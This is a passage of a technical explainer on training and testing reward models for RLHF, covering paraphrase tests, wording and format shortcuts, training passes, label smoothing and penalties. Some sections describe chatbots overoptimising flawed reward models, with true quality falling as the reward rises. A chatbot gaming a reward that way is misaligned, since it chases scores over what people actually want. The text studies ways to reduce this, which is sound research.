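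The researchers then replaced the eight responses with paraphrases. The scoring-layer models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit models fell to about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models were ranking almost all the paraphrases the wrong way round. A language model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so raising the probability of one phrase for agreeing takes probability from other phrases that would fit in the same place, and lowering the probability of a phrase for disagreeing frees some for its synonyms. Training on the original words can therefore push the paraphrases in the opposite direction. A scoring layer avoids this if the language model represents both wordings by similar vectors, as it evidently did here.

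The ordinary held-out test missed the fault completely because it used new statements but the same eight responses as the training data. When responses repeat across examples, a test needs to hold out responses as well as inputs.

Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on real preference data, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. To make the reworded test, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in UltraFeedback's test set or translate them into French or Spanish. They repeated the experiment, training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. The table shows average accuracy.

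| Training source | Test pairs | Scoring layer | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

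The scoring-layer models trained on UltraFeedback lost almost nine points on reworded responses, so they too relied partly on wording. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because a paraphrase can tidy up a clumsy response. If the annotator rejected the response for being clumsy, the original label no longer fits. Having people judge a sample of the reworded pairs again would help check for this.

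Changing the responses also reduces accuracy more than changing the question. When LeVine and colleagues translated only the source texts, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3%. When they translated only the summaries, it fell to 65.7% and calibration error rose to 20.0%. In a further test they scrambled words at random, and accuracy fell less than they had expected even when the source text was complete nonsense. This suggests that the model judged summaries partly without regard to the source text. The result comes from one older model, but the check is easy to run and worth copying, because a reward model that ranks responses nearly as well without the question is relying on a shortcut.

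### Changes that should leave the ranking alone

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 alterations, including paraphrasing, to pairs from RewardBench, the widely used predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. Some follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, a missing word, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to particular subjects, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most alterations change both responses in the same way, so the better one should still score higher even if both are less well presented.

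Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-scoring reward models, seven discriminative and three generative, and both kinds lost accuracy when the pairs were altered. Some alterations reduced accuracy to below chance. The discriminative model that ranked first on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

The clearest case of a shortcut is in RewardBench's mathematical pairs, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Razin and colleagues used RewardBench's mathematical pairs in their tests, so the difference in format may also have helped some of their models.

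Some drops have a less clear cause. One alteration adds the comment "good" to each line of the faulty program and "bad" to each line of the working one. A model that prefers the faulty program because of these comments is easy to mislead, but it may not have memorised anything.

Wu and colleagues also tried to train the weakness away. They had a language model paraphrase each training response y into ỹ, and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

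loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

Here s is the annotators' rating of the response, and α is the strength of the penalty, which was 10 in this experiment. The first term fits ratings of single responses, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty would work alongside the pairwise loss. The table gives accuracy before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench category | Standard training | With the penalty |
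|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category. In chat, it cut the drop from 15.3 points to 7.9, whereas adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples only cut it to 12.2. The benefit also extended well beyond paraphrases. On mathematics and code, the drop under the other alterations shrank from 21.9 points to 16.6, even though the drop under paraphrasing alone grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5.

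The penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four categories, by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. Wu and colleagues trust the altered pairs more, because shortcuts can inflate scores on the original ones. That is a fair argument for mathematics, where the shortcut is known, but for safety the penalised model did worse on both the original and the altered pairs.

### Responses from other models

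Reward models often have to judge responses from a language model that wrote none of their training pairs. In RLHF, this mismatch grows during training as the chatbot's responses drift away from the ones annotators compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the original chatbot's responses gives an inconsistent estimate for the later chatbot, so even unlimited data from the original chatbot may not produce the right reward model.

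A developer can isolate this effect by keeping the questions and the labelling method fixed and changing only the source of the responses. Lin and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback. They generated new responses to its held-out questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a further-trained version of Llama 3, and had GPT-4 label the pairs using the dataset's original procedure. Scoring-layer models ranked these pairs more accurately than implicit models did.

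The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites this work for a drop of up to 7% when another model writes the responses. In the original paper, 7% is the largest gap between implicit and scoring-layer models across five settings. Three of those settings changed the questions, writers and annotators together, and a fourth changed only the questions. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when only the writer changes.

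Lin and colleagues' broader tests show that such a drop in accuracy is easy to overstate. Their scoring-layer models trained on UltraFeedback scored between 77.5% and 82.5% on held-out pairs from that source, and 12 to 14 points lower on average across five other datasets. But GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, while people labelled most of the others, and a model that has perfectly learned one judge's preferences will still disagree with another judge. The smallest model got only 58.0% right on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but a model of the same size trained on those comparisons reached only 70.4%. It is therefore fairer to measure the shortfall from 70.4%, which makes it about 12 points, than from 100%, which makes it 42.

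Calibration needs the same test, because confidence can be most misleading on responses that are only slightly unfamiliar. As LeVine and colleagues replaced more words in the summaries, accuracy fell first, and confidence fell to match it only once the text was badly garbled. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tracked a reward on 25,600 answers from a small language model training against that reward, and the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers for all 100 steps. That check relied on an answer key, which most preference data lack.

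### New subject areas

The last test uses questions from a different subject, and its results are the hardest to interpret. A reward model may fail on chemistry questions because it learned a shortcut from chat data, or because the underlying language model is weak at chemistry. Malik and colleagues found that the starting model mattered more than the preference data for mathematics. Reward models built on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 beat some built on language models ten times as large. The preference data mattered more in other areas, with one training set helping most on safety and another on factual accuracy.

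A low score on a new benchmark may also reflect its format. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on RewardBench. Familiarity with the old questions could explain some of the fall, since about 70% of the new ones were previously unreleased and come from real chatbot users. But the format also changed, from choosing between two responses to picking the one good response out of four. A model that ranks a good response above a bad one 90% of the time would rank it above all three bad ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.9³), so the change in format alone could account for most of a 20-point fall.

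Malik and colleagues have separate evidence that developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the models Malik's team trained. A benchmark no longer works as a held-out set once developers use its scores to choose between models.

### Matching results to causes

A model that does well on unseen pairs from its training source but badly elsewhere has probably learned shortcuts. Memorising details peculiar to one training pair doesn't help on a different pair, so whatever raised the held-out accuracy must recur throughout the source. Razin and colleagues' implicit models fit this pattern, since the wording they relied on appeared in every training pair and every ordinary test pair. Memorisation can still raise held-out accuracy if there is a leak between the training and held-out sets, so developers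 should check for repeated inputs and responses before concluding that the model learned shortcuts.

A model can have both faults, and a failure limited to new subjects may come from a lack of knowledge. The table assumes a clean split and enough test pairs to make the differences reliable.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises, held-out accuracy holds | Overconfidence, perhaps from memorised labels | Whether dividing all scores by a constant removes the rise |
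| Training accuracy far above held-out accuracy, which holds steady | Memorisation that has not yet harmed the ranking | How many deliberately flipped labels the model reproduces |
| Training accuracy rises, held-out accuracy falls | Overfitting in the strict sense | Whether an earlier saved version ranks held-out pairs better |
| Held-out accuracy high, accuracy on reworded pairs low | Shortcut based on wording or format | Whether people still prefer the same responses after rewording |
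| Accuracy holds on reworded pairs but falls on other models' responses | Shortcut based on the style of the original writers, or closer pairs | How well a model trained on the new responses does |
| Accuracy falls only in new subjects | Missing knowledge, or a shortcut that works only in the old subjects | Whether the underlying language model can answer the questions itself |
| Accuracy low even on training pairs | Too little training, or labels that contradict each other | How often two annotators agree on the same pair |

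## Choosing batches and the number of passes over the data

An early reason to train a reward model on each pair only once comes from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine responses to each input, because one ranking yields many pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

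### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

Suppose a labeller ranks nine answers to the egg question. They form 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. In a shuffled dataset, the best answer's eight pairs are scattered through each pass, and it wins all of them. Eight separate updates push its score up, and the pairwise loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so the model can lower the loss effectively just by recognising the text. The worst answer is pushed down eight times. The fifth-place answer wins four times and loses four times, so the pushes on it roughly cancel.

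Ouyang and colleagues gave much the same explanation. Their model tended to overfit when trained on the data a second time, so repeating texts within a pass had a similar effect. The 36 pairs also contain less information than 36 independent labels would. If the first answer beats the second and the second beats the third, the label comparing the first with the third adds nothing. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking contains about as much information as the answers to 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no questions.

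Their remedy was to put all the pairs from one input into the same batch, the set of examples that training uses for one update, and to average their losses:

loss for one input = −(1/36) × the sum, over the 36 pairs, of log σ(preferred score − rejected score).

The algorithm now computes all 36 pushes from the same weights and makes one update. If all nine scores start equal, the best answer gets an upward push of 8 × 0.5 / 36, or about 0.11, and the fifth gets none. As Lambert points out, the averaging also keeps an input with more responses from contributing more to the loss just because it produces more pairs. Without it, an input with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

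Grouping the pairs also saves computation. A discriminative model scores each response on its own, so it can score nine responses in nine forward passes and reuse those scores for all 36 pairs. Handling the pairs separately takes 72 forward passes. A generative model that compares two responses in one text would still have to process every pair.

Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out data, but they give no figures. Some of the gain may have come from making fewer updates. With 64 examples in a batch, one pass over a dataset of nine-response rankings takes 36 times as many updates when each example is a single pair as when each example is an input with all 36 of its pairs.

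The final reward model had 6 billion weights and trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.000009. Each batch held 64 inputs and up to 2,304 pairs, so one pass over roughly 33,000 inputs took only about 516 updates. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but more passes quickly and visibly worsened the held-out loss.

### One pass or two

Recent papers mostly follow the custom of training for one pass. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) both do so, at a learning rate of 0.00001. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry models for one pass and its generative models for three, citing earlier work for the claim that Bradley-Terry models overfit after the first pass. This difference is weak evidence about the two formats, because the Bradley-Terry models were given one pass on the expectation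 that they would overfit. *OSReward* (2026) trained a model that produces a written judgment of whether a computer-using agent completed its task. Training ran for three passes, but the developers kept the version from the end of the first because performance levelled off there.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter discriminative reward model on 82,000 pairs, some from public datasets and some they generated. They used a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 256 pairs, so one pass took about 320 updates. One pass gave better results than longer runs, but they don't report by how much. They chose between reward models mainly by RewardBench score, so the finding may concern accuracy on a public benchmark more than fit to held-out pairs.

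Verhoeven and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights for three passes, longer than necessary, to study memorisation. Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs were both best after the first pass. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the total. Earlier studies suggest that LoRA leads to less memorisation than training all the weights, so held-out performance might have declined sooner with full training.

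Their training logs also show the memorisation directly. The loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, when the pairs began to repeat. Any developer who trains for more than one pass can look for the same drop in the log.

Malik and colleagues, however, found that a second pass can help. For *RewardBench 2*, they trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes. The first sweep used two starting models, Tulu 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two datasets. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. The table shows average scores on *RewardBench 2*.

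| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu model, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu model, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen model, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two passes scored highest in four of the five rows and three passes in none, so the researchers dropped three-pass training from their later experiments. Two models trained with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and another such pair scored 72.9 and 71.9. Because identical settings can give scores about a point apart, the second pass's gains of 0.3 and 1.1 are too small to trust, but its gains of 2.9 and 3.5 are less likely to be noise.

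Malik and colleagues also note that eight of their 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and data, were trained for two passes. If one and two passes worked equally well and the researchers had tried both equally often, about nine of the best models would have had two passes. The count shows that a second pass is often harmless, but not that it usually helps.

Overtraining the reward model affected some later uses more than others. At the highest learning rate, training for three passes instead of one lowered the benchmark score from 55.6 to 49.8. When the reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the average score on a set of tasks fell from 51.5 to 48.0. When the researchers used it to train a chatbot with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the chatbot's average barely changed, from 60.7 to 60.2. But they reported the best chatbot saved during each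 set of PPO runs, which could hide a decline later in training.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the measures differ. Ouyang and colleagues saw held-out loss get worse, while Malik and colleagues measured accuracy on a benchmark. Overconfidence can raise the loss even when the ranking stays the same or improves. The InstructGPT paper reports a similar difference between measures in the chatbot's first stage of training, which made 16 passes over answers that people had written. Held-out loss got worse after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving.

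Two 2026 papers on fine-tuning language models show that this gap between loss and quality is common but not universal. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, stopping based on held-out loss would have ended training after around two passes, yet an automated judge rated the models at least as highly after eight. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, a study of code-writing models, the pass with the lowest held-out loss was also among the best on the programming tests. Neither paper covers reward-model training, so their results apply here only by analogy. The gap also can't explain Verhoeven and colleagues' results, because accuracy fell too in their experiments.

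Learning rate probably matters more. At a low rate, a second pass may only complete training that the first pass left incomplete. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of passes gives a rough measure of total training. The next table arranges the nine runs with the Tulu model and Tulu data by that product, in millionths.

| Learning rate × passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
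| Score | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 and 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The scores rise to a peak at 6 and then fall. One pass at a learning rate of 0.000003 and three passes at 0.000001 have the same product and the same score. With nine runs and noise of about a point, this is only suggestive, but it implies that the best number of passes depends on the learning rate. A developer who finds that a second pass helps may have set the rate too low.

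The product doesn't transfer between projects, because batch size and dataset size determine how many updates a pass contains. One pass over 82,000 pairs takes 320 updates with batches of 256 but about 2,560 with batches of 32. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that one pass was best, although its low learning rate and large batches should have favoured a second. Its model was about nine times as large as those in Malik's sweep, and larger models may memorise sooner. Verhoeven and colleagues found slightly more memorisation with 3 billion weights than with 1 billion. The harm from longer training may also have been small, like the differences in the Skywork row, which has almost the same number of pairs.

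Label quality could also matter. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, about one label in six would go against the majority view, and a model can fit those labels only by memorising them. PRISM and Community record the choices of individual users, which are probably just as variable. The Tulu labels all come from one language model, which is likely to be more consistent, so the reward model would have fewer exceptions to memorise on a second pass. No one has tested this explanation by repeating the sweep on the same pairs with different levels of label noise.

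### A procedure for choosing

A developer can settle the number of passes with a handful of runs.

1. Group the pairs by input and average the loss within each group. If the training software accepts only separate pairs, keep one or two pairs per input, or at least put all the pairs from an input in the same batch. Hold out whole inputs for testing.

2. Fix the batch size and tune the learning rate with one pass. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* found a broad workable range, from 0.000002 to 0.00004. Its researchers then compared two rates in trial runs on 75,000 pairs, using the loss on 512 pairs from 64 held-out inputs to choose between them. Several rates, each about three times the last, are a sensible start.

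3. Train for two passes at the best rate and at the next lower one. Each run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule. Many schedules lower the rate as training proceeds, so a model saved a third of the way through a three-pass run differs from one trained for a single pass. On InstructGPT's schedule, which falls along a cosine curve to 10% of the starting rate, the rate would still be at 78% at that point.

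4. Use the full dataset for this comparison. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, training on half as many problems moved the best stopping point one pass later, from the second to the third on one test and from the first to the second on another. A number of passes chosen on a small sample may therefore be too high for the full dataset.

5. Compare the runs on the same held-out pairs, by accuracy and by loss after rescaling, and on at least one set of pairs from another source. Repeat the best setting with a different random seed to see how much the results vary by chance. If two passes don't beat one by more than that, keep the one-pass model, which costs half as much to train. Try three passes only if the second brought a clear gain.

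Very small datasets call for closer monitoring. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had only 1,130 preference pairs and held out a tenth of them. Its reward model trained for up to three passes, with regular checks of the held-out loss. Training stopped after three checks in a row without improvement, and the researchers kept the version with the lowest loss. With 113 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of more than four points, so the researchers could hardly have distinguished successive versions by accuracy alone.

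## Changing the labels or adding a penalty

Stopping after one pass limits memorisation, but it ends training while the model could still learn from accurate labels. Developers who want to train for longer, or who have little data, can keep the discriminative model and change the labels, the loss or the weight of each pair.

### Labels that soften during training

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing for responses that appear in very few comparisons. Each pair has a label y, the probability that the first response is better. The label starts at 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. Each pass then has two steps.

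1. Train the model on the current labels with the loss −y log σ(m) − (1 − y) log σ(−m), where m is the first response's score minus the second's.
2. Move each label towards the model's own probability: new y = (1 − β) y + β σ(m).

The constant β sets how fast the labels change. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 for language models, so after each pass the old value has a 30% weight in the new label.

Two invented pairs show the effect, with a table of scores in place of a language model. A hundred people compared A with B, and 73 of them chose A. One person compared C with D and chose C. All scores start equal. In each round, the margin moves by a constant times the gap between the average label and the model's probability. The constant is 4 for A and B but 0.04 for C and D, because A and B were compared a hundred times as often.

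| Stage | Margin of A over B | Average label for A | Margin of C over D | Label for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 0.65 |
| After round 2 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.026 | 0.55 |

The margin of A over B is already close to its best value of 1.0. The label for C weakens before the model has learned much from it, so the margin of C over D levels off below 0.03, whereas with a hard label it would grow indefinitely.

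In real preference data almost every pair has a single label, so the method has to rely on features that pairs share. In the earlier dataset, annotators chose the specific answer in 73 pairs and the vague one in 27. Once the model has learned the general rule, it gives the recorded choice in a dissenting pair a probability of about 0.27. The method then lowers that pair's label from 1 to 0.49, which reduces the push to memorize the exception from 0.73 to 0.22.

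But if the model learned to favour long answers in the first pass, the same arithmetic weakens the labels of pairs in which people rightly preferred a short one. The labels also come to depend on the model. Once every label equals the model's own probability, the gradient of the loss is zero and training stops, whatever the scores are. Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that all scores must be equal at any such point, but their proof assumes that all comparisons of the same two options share one label, whereas the algorithm gives each comparison its own. Whether the labels are shared or separate, the result depends on how fast they change relative to the scores.

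On the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, models soon overfitted under the plain loss, but with data smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Zhu and colleagues then trained a small chatbot against each reward model. They used the saved version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss, so the plain model already had the benefit of early stopping. The true reward, measured by the larger model that had supplied the labels, began to fall within a few thousand steps with the plain reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. On summaries, the two reward models differed little in accuracy, but the chatbots trained against them differed clearly.

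The method needs little extra computation, mainly to recompute the labels after each pass. But it needs a good validation set, because one bad round of labels can spoil later training. Zhu and colleagues therefore went back to the best saved version of the model after every pass. The later comparisons of remedies described below omit this method, so the evidence for it still comes from reward models of up to 3 billion weights and synthetic labels.

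### Keeping the word-prediction layer

Training the whole network can also damage what the language model has already learned. The scoring layer starts with random weights u, and the slope of the loss with respect to a response's vector is the push multiplied by u. The first updates therefore move the vectors along a random direction unrelated to quality. The scoring layer can adapt to the altered vectors of its training pairs, but unfamiliar kinds of responses may end up with vectors that it scores inaccurately.

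Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the word-prediction layer alongside the scoring layer. Both layers read the same vectors, and training reduces a mixture of two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss, where text loss = −log σ(0.1 × log P(preferred response | input)).

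The text loss rises if an update makes the preferred response harder to predict, so it keeps the vectors close to a form the model can still use to write text. It needs no data beyond the preference pairs. Its weight, α, is 0.01 by default. Accuracy on new sources was worse without the text loss, and also when α was 0.1.

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2B. The models were trained on data from Unified-Feedback, and the other two columns show their accuracy on tests from different sources. In the "fixed network" rows, training updated only the scoring layers.

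| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Fixed network | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Plain ranking loss | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Fixed network | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Plain ranking loss | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
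| 400,000 | Fixed network | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Plain ranking loss | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The results with 8,000 training pairs are the best evidence that plain training damages the network's features. The plain model beat the fixed one by about four points on the training source but lost to it by almost four on HHH-Alignment. With more data, the plain model overtook the fixed one on both outside tests, but adding the text loss still helped.

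Part of the gain in the table could come from a larger scoring layer, because the models with a text loss used a two-layer version and the plain models used a single layer. Yang and colleagues also tested single-layer models with the text loss on RewardBench. After training on 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised the average from 64.5 to 69.5 for Gemma 2B and from 68.2 to 78.3 for Mistral 7B, so the larger scoring layer can't explain the whole improvement. Averaging the scores of three separately trained plain models also helped in every setting, but it takes three times as much training and usually helped less.

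The text loss also seems to limit the harm from wrong labels. When the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs, most of the other reward models led to severe overoptimisation. With the text loss, the true quality of the chosen responses rose and then showed no marked decline. However, random flips are easier to resist than systematic annotator errors because they don't form a pattern that a model could learn.

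Sun and colleagues later took a released 2-billion-parameter reward model trained with the text loss and suppressed the internal features that respond to formatting. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on pairs in which the worse answer had the richer style. The text loss protects pretrained features, but the model must still have relied on formatting as a shortcut.

### Penalties on the scores

If the only problem is that the margins are too large, dividing all the scores by a constant after training is enough. A penalty during training is also meant to change what the model learns. For example, adding 0.01 × m² to the loss on each pair, where m is the margin, puts the minimum loss at a margin of about 2.8, and further training doesn't widen the margin beyond that.

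*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* reaches a similar result by another method. Its model returns a preference probability and a measure of confidence in it, and the loss includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a prior distribution. The paper proves that this loss has a single minimum, at a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The proof treats the outputs for one pair as variables that can be set freely, so it guarantees moderate margins but does not show which features the network uses to produce them.

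In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined which part of a reward model changes as margins grow. With a fixed network, the scoring weights have to grow. But when the researchers trained whole networks, the overall size of the scoring weights stayed close to its starting value of 1, while the response vectors moved apart and the distances between preferred and rejected responses became more uneven. They argue that a growing spread in the lengths of the vectors is a major cause of poor generalisation.

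Their remedy adds a penalty for each batch:

penalty = λ × (average of all scores in the batch)².

As written, this formula puts no direct limit on margins. Scores of 6 and −6 average zero, just like two scores of 0, so neither pair incurs a penalty. The paper's explanation uses a slope proportional to each response's own score, but the formula's slope is proportional to the batch average. Penalising the square of every score would produce the kind of slope the paper describes, and would limit margins. A developer adopting the method should check which version the code uses.

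The printed formula does limit the constant that the ranking loss leaves undetermined for each input, because with randomly drawn batches the penalty stays low only if the average score is near zero on most inputs.

Hong and colleagues trained on about 51,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. They tested on new inputs, on responses from four new language models, and on both together. In all three cases, the penalty reduced the spread in vector lengths and gave rankings closer to those from the other reward model. It also did better than two stricter limits on the margin. One was the hinge loss, and the other divided the margin by √(r_a² + r_b²), where r_a and r_b are the two scores, which capped the result at √2 and the model's confidence at about 80%. In a larger test, a chatbot trained against an 8-billion-weight reward model with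 the penalty wrote responses 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbots.

Xie and colleagues later found no benefit from the same penalty when they trained Gemma 2B on 80,000 pairs and searched widely for the best learning rate for the plain loss. The plain model averaged 72.25 on RewardBench and the penalised model 72.23. The comparison covers one small model on one benchmark and doesn't repeat Hong's tests on new writers, but it suggests that careful tuning of the plain loss can achieve some of what a penalty appears to add.

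### Changing how much each pair counts

Xie and colleagues' own remedy, NormBT, corrects the uneven updates that come from the distance between response vectors. It multiplies the ranking loss on each pair by

weight = running average distance / distance for this pair.

NormBT doubles the weight of a pair whose responses are half as far apart as usual. The distances are already available during training, so the method adds very little computation. It raised the RewardBench average by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of two starting models and two datasets. The average gain was about 5 points in mathematics and code, where a correct and an incorrect answer often look alike. Without the running average, the Gemma score fell to 67.78, well below the score with the plain loss. NormBT helps a model learn fine distinctions, but it does not cure memorisation. Near-identical responses can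 also be near-ties with unreliable labels, and giving those pairs more weight could make memorisation worse.

Pair weights can also target a shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used them to target the preference for long, heavily formatted answers. It measured this preference with RM-Bench, a test that presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The better answer has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the worse answer has the richer style in Hard pairs.

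The researchers estimated each pair's effect without retraining the model tens of thousands of times. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the data, then checked whether the loss on a training pair rose and fell with the loss on each group of test pairs. If a pair's loss moves with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on Hard pairs. They combined these measurements into weights meant to lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a new model on the reweighted pairs.

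The experiments used the method on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and about 74,500 Skywork pairs. One version had targets for the three difficulty levels, and the other had separate targets for each level in each of five subject areas.

| Test | Ordinary training | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
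| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The ordinary model did worse than chance on Hard pairs, a clear sign that it had learned a shortcut. Reweighting with three targets raised accuracy by 14 points on Hard pairs but lowered it by 14 on Easy pairs and slightly on Normal pairs. Style affected the reweighted model less, but the model was no better at telling good content from bad. Using fifteen targets gave a better balance on RM-Bench but a larger drop on RewardBench 2.

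The three-target version lowered accuracy by 44 points on Easy pairs about harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, because the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. Restoring those weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and preserved the gain on Hard pairs.

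RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a fully independent check. The measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, not counting retraining, but other models can reuse the weights. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and by 13.6 for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

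### When the data contain ratings

Some datasets record a numerical rating for every response, and developers then choose whether to turn the ratings into pairs at all. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compared two squared losses, with s for the rating and r for the model's score:

pointwise loss = (r_a − s_a)²

pairwise loss = [(r_a − r_b) − (s_a − s_b)]².

Suppose a rater scores two answers about eggs 9 and 7, and two answers about taxes 5 and 3. The gap within each pair is 2. The pointwise model also has to learn why the egg answers score four points higher, but the pairwise model can ignore that difference because it cancels when the two scores in a pair are subtracted.

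Lee and colleagues assume that a rating is the sum of a part the model can represent and an arbitrary amount that depends only on the input. When the model comes from a finite set of candidates, the error bound for pointwise training includes a term for the misfit this amount causes, which doesn't shrink with more data. The pairwise bound has no such term. For linear models, neither method is always better. Subtracting the ratings of two responses to the same input removes the bias but discards information, which hurts accuracy when such responses rarely differ in quality.

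They also trained linear scoring layers on fixed Llama vectors for 800 inputs, using ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per input, the pairwise version chose better responses under all three raters. With 512, the gap between its choice and the best available response was 10% to 24% smaller. The advantage wasn't consistent with only a handful of responses per input, and preference datasets rarely have more.

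These results don't carry over directly to the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no numerical target. The squared pairwise loss reaches its minimum when the margin equals the rating gap, so widening the margin further raises the loss. Many developers instead put the gap inside the ranking loss, as −log σ(m − gap). That loss still has no minimum, and it pushes margins wider more strongly than the plain ranking loss does. Its record is mixed. It lowered Xie and colleagues' RewardBench averages by about one point for both starting models, and it lowered Yang and colleagues' Mistral average from 68.2 to 62.8 with 40,000 pairs.

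### Matching the remedy to the cause

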